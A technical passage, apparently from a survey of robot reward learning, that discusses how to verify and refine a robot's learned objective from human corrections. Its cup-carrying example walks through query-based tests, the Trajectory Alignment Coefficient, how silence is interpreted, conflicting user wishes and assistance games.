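In their test, the robot answers a short list of questions, such as which of two motions it scores better, and passes if its answers match the person's. If the robot plans with the same objective it uses to answer, each question checks an inequality in the weights. The tester can drop any question whose answer follows from the others. In one grid world with an island surrounded by water, two questions were enough to verify any such robot. One checked that the robot prefers reaching the goal to crossing more land, and the other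 that it prefers crossing land to crossing water.

Two questions are also enough to check the cup robot with the tray at 20 cm, if the person accepts any height within 1 cm of 15 cm. The robot always prefers the height closer to the one it plans. If it prefers 15 cm to 13 cm, its planned height is above 14 cm, and if it prefers 15 cm to 17 cm, its planned height is below 16 cm.

A pass-or-fail test doesn't show how far off a failing robot is, but the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, gives a graded score. It compares a person's ranking of a set of motions with the ranking under an objective. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs of motions that the two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.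 The table applies both tests with the tray at 20 cm, using heights of 12, 15, 17 and 19 cm for the ranking.

| Weights | Planned height | Two-question test | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.333) | 18.3 cm | fails | −0.33 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 15.0 cm | passes | 1.00 |
| (0.7, −0.83) | 14.2 cm | passes | 0.67 |
| (1.4, −2) | 12.5 cm | fails | 0.33 |

The weights (0.7, −0.83) pass because they produce an acceptable height, although they rank 12 cm above 17 cm and the person doesn't. The better test depends on whether the robot will always carry out its best plan or must sometimes choose between worse ones, for example because something blocks the way. With the tray at 10 cm, neither test could distinguish the four lists of weights.

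The coefficient is an independent check only if the robot hasn't learned from the same comparisons. Muslimani and colleagues have since trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of it, and this kind of training requires separate comparisons for testing.

### How far the tests can be trusted

Reading the robot's weights would be the fastest test, and the directional method makes this possible, but people can't usually state their own weights for comparison. Brown and colleagues therefore build a test from people's preferences. They ask someone to compare pairs of motions, estimate the person's reward from the answers, and keep only the questions needed for the test.

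In a driving simulation with a program in place of the person, the best tests classified every objective correctly. One of them needed only six of the 100 comparisons the program had answered. In a pilot study with preferences from real people, the resulting test was 72% accurate. The study was small, but it suggests that errors in people's answers can limit verification as much as they limit learning.

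Brown and colleagues also proved that two queries can verify a robot across every environment with the same states and reward. The test is far from practical, because the tester must be able to build any environment and see the robot's entire policy in it. The cup robot shows why two queries can be enough. Exact planned heights at two tray positions give two lines that cross at a single pair of weights. That pair determines the plan for every other position.

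These proofs all assume that the robot acts on the objective it reports. A robot whose planner gets stuck in a local minimum could answer every question correctly and still carry the cup badly. The exact tests also assume that the person and the robot share the same features, so they don't reliably detect a missing feature.

Recent work on robot rewards mostly concerns neural networks that score videos of a robot, rather than short lists of weights. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three of these models with people's ratings of real robot runs. When people rated one run above another, the models agreed in 72 to 77% of cases for picking up and placing objects, but in only 52 to 62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. The models often gave high scores to motions that made progress but did something people disliked. In one example, all three scored a run highly in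 which the robot lifted a lid as instructed but knocked it into a bowl.

*RoboReward* (2026), which introduced a benchmark for such models, similarly found that they are far worse at judging robots than at judging images or text. *GIFT* (2026) warns that a reward learned from particular objects and arrangements may give unpredictable results with new ones. Its method is meant to connect the reward to the person's broader intent.

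These results show what a test should contain, though they don't measure how well directional learning works. Tian and colleagues attribute the problem to the scarcity of bad behaviour in the training data, and a test containing only good motions would miss it too. A robot that learns from corrections already has examples of motions that someone wanted to change. But the weights it has not ruled out fit every correction it has used, so it would have to hold some corrections out of the learning for testing. When a session has only three or four corrections, that leaves the robot much less to learn from.

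### What a list of possible objectives adds

Before starting a new task, a directional robot can check what it has learned by planning with several widely separated weights from its remaining set, which a robot with a single estimate cannot do. If the plans are nearly the same, the differences between the weights don't matter for this task. If the plans range from 12.5 to 18.3 cm, the robot can show the person both extremes and ask which is better. People can inspect these plans without understanding the weights behind them.

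This makes the explicit set more useful for alignment than not needing precise corrections, which mainly makes teaching easier. But the check can miss an error, because after one wrong push, every weight vector left in the set may produce the same bad plan.

### What silence means

People can correct only what they notice. Amin and colleagues say that a robot's suboptimal action arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the person doesn't realise it is suboptimal. That is reasonable when the robot takes a slightly inefficient route, but not when it moves a cup dangerously close to something the person can't see.

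Silence can't make the directional method discard the right weights, but it is risky to treat the end of corrections as proof of success. Suppose a motion is equally likely to be good or bad, and the person corrects every bad motion they see and no good ones. If they watch 90% of the time, silence raises the chance that the motion is good from 50% to 91%. If they watch half the time, the chance rises only to 67%.

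In their work on safety limits, Xie and colleagues assume that the person considered everything the robot did before an emergency stop to be safe. If the person was looking away, inattention counts as approval. The robot could distinguish the two by prompting the person for explicit confirmation at the end of a run, which would take one key press.

### When wishes change or conflict

Hard cuts assume that the person's wishes stay the same. After the first three corrections, the cup robot's remaining weights give planned heights between 7.5 and 10.2 cm. If the owner later prefers 12 cm, they will push up on every attempt, but the robot can only approach 10.2 cm. The longer the owner has taught the robot, the less it can adapt when their wishes change. Jin and colleagues' algorithm also stops learning once it reaches its maximum number of corrections.

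The region of acceptable weights in Xie and colleagues' method allows some variation in what a person wants. It can represent someone who is happy with anything from 8 to 9 cm, but not someone who changes their mind.

One remedy is to forget old cuts. If the robot used only the last ten corrections, the owner could move it to 12 cm once the earlier ones expired. But the robot's estimate would never become more precise than ten cuts allow. It could instead discard old cuts only when the owner keeps pushing the same way and the plan barely moves. Either an early mistake or a change of mind would produce this pattern, and forgetting is the right response to both.

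Two people with different wishes cause a similar problem. Suppose one wants the cup at 8.3 cm and the other at 12 cm. Both push up at 5 and 7.5 cm. At 10.2 cm, the first person pushes down, which removes the second person's weights. If the robot then plans 9 cm and the second person pushes up, that removes the first person's weights too. The robot ends up between 9 and 10.2 cm, which neither person wants, and the outcome depends on who corrected it and when.

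When people disagree about how the robot should behave, averaging their pushes favours whoever corrects it more often. Keeping a separate set of remaining possible weights for each person works when the robot serves them one at a time. Xie and colleagues mention a restaurant robot whose customers differ in how close they are comfortable letting it come, and it could keep a different distance at each table. If two people share a table, learning each person's weights more accurately would show more clearly how their wishes conflict, but somebody would still have to decide whose wishes count for more.

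### Robots that stay uncertain

Researchers often call Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cooperative game an assistance game. A robot in such a game keeps a probability for each possible objective and uses these probabilities to choose its actions, including actions that help it learn more about the objective.

Uncertainty alone makes little difference to the cup robot's plan. Suppose the tray is at 20 cm and the robot considers the weights (0, 0.333), (0.5, −0.5) and (1.4, −2) equally likely. Because the cost is a weighted sum, the plan with the lowest expected cost is the best plan for the average weights. That plan is 14.5 cm. The directional robot, which plans with the centre of its remaining set of weights, chooses 14.2 cm.

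When the robot can ask a question, it needs probabilities to decide whether the answer is worth interrupting the person. A remaining set without probabilities can show only that the plans differ. At 14.5 cm, the robot expects to lose 0.082 on average compared with knowing the right height, so it should ask if a question would settle the height and bother the person by less than that.

Probabilities also reduce the effect of mistaken pushes. Suppose the robot assumes that 5% of pushes go the wrong way, and it starts with equal probability on both sides of a cut. A mistaken push lowers the probability of the side with the person's weights from 50% to 5%. If the robot repeats the motion and the person now pushes the right way, the probability returns to 50%, and another correct push raises it to 95%. A hard cut corresponds to an assumed error rate of zero. The robot can treat silence as evidence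 in the same way, weighted by how likely the person is to be watching.

This flexibility depends on having a realistic model of the person. If people push the wrong way 30% of the time and the robot assumes 5%, a few unlucky pushes can make it confident in the wrong weights. A robot that assumes the person's wishes are fixed also changes its estimate less easily as evidence builds up, even if it never rules anything out completely. It needs to allow for drift in those wishes, as Losey and O'Malley's filter does. The calculations can also require a lot of computation, so Bajcsy and colleagues had to use a shortcut while someone was holding the arm.

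The directional method updates quickly and needs no estimate of how often people make mistakes. If every correction is valid, the person's weights are certain, not just highly likely, to stay in the set.

Both approaches still need a separate test. Brown and colleagues point out that work on assistance games aims for the robot to eventually learn the person's values but provides no way to check whether it has. Their questions would work for both kinds of robot. An uncertain robot could report how confident it is in each answer, and a robot that learns from the direction of corrections could report whether all of its remaining weights give the same answer.
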